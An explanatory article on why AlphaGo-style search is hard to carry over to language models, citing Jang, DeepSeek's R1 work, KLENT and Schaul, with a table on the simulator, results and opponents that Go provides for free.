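Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the search in AlphaGo depends on two things that language models lack, one of which is a short list of options. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, but a language model halfway through an argument could continue in a practically unlimited number of ways.

AlphaGo Zero's selection rule compares moves by their visit counts and average values, so it works only if the search visits the same move repeatedly. Jang thinks a language model would almost never generate the same thought twice. If 100 passes of a search produced 100 different thoughts, each would have 1% of the visits, and the model could not use the visit shares to learn which thought was best.

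The other is a reliable estimate of whether an unfinished attempt will succeed. A Go network can learn to judge an unfinished game, so the search can stop after a few moves and use that judgement. Predicting whether a half-written program or a partial proof will succeed is much harder. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a failed attempt at tree search in the paper on its R1 reasoning model, and the Dwarkesh Podcast's study notes give these same two reasons for the failure.

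Without search, language models usually learn from the final result, and that result doesn't show which parts of a long answer deserve credit for it. Jang ran into this problem by accident when his Go program trained for several weeks only on moves from won games and got stuck at a 50% win rate against KataGo. In his example, two equal programs play 100 games of about 300 moves each. If a single better move decides one of those games, training on all the winners' moves mixes it with thousands of moves that teach the program nothing.

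This doesn't rule out search for language models. Jang, who says he isn't a specialist in their reasoning, expects some form of look-ahead to return, perhaps first in mathematics, where promising paths are easier to tell from bad ones. KLENT shows that self-play can work without search during training, but its formula still compares a value for every legal move, so it too relies on a manageable list of options.

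Exact feedback has carried over from games to language models more easily than search has. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its R1 model, on mathematics and programming tasks with answers that a computer could check. The model learned to solve problems by writing out long reasoning, although Jang notes that it got worse at writing and at open-ended questions.

### What Go provides for free

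A game of Go comes with three things that a designer has to find or build for most other tasks:

| | Go | Formal mathematics | Most other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact simulator** | The rules determine every new position | A proof checker applies the rules of logic | The effects of an action are uncertain |
| **Certain result** | Every finished game has a score | A complete proof is valid or it isn't | Success may be delayed, partial or disputed |
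| **Equal opponent** | The program plays a copy of itself | Someone has to supply problems of the right difficulty | A copy can play the other side in a negotiation, but not in a laboratory |

A system can make mistakes in an exact simulator without doing any harm. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games and use up only computing time, while a robot or a company would have to deal with the consequences of its failures. Even MuZero practised in an environment that applied the true rules.

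Self-play automatically provides an opponent of equal strength, so the need for one is easy to overlook. A network with random weights can learn from games against a copy of itself, but it would fail every problem in a mathematics competition and learn nothing from its failures. DeepSeek avoided this by starting R1-Zero from a model that had already learned from human text and could solve some of the problems.

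Schaul suggests another way to get suitable problems. In the system he imagines for mathematics, an agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement on a given list, and a proof checker verifies its work. The agent can also write smaller statements and prove those first, as steps towards the harder ones. The checker only tests whether a proof is correct, so the agent has to learn for itself which of its statements are worth proving.
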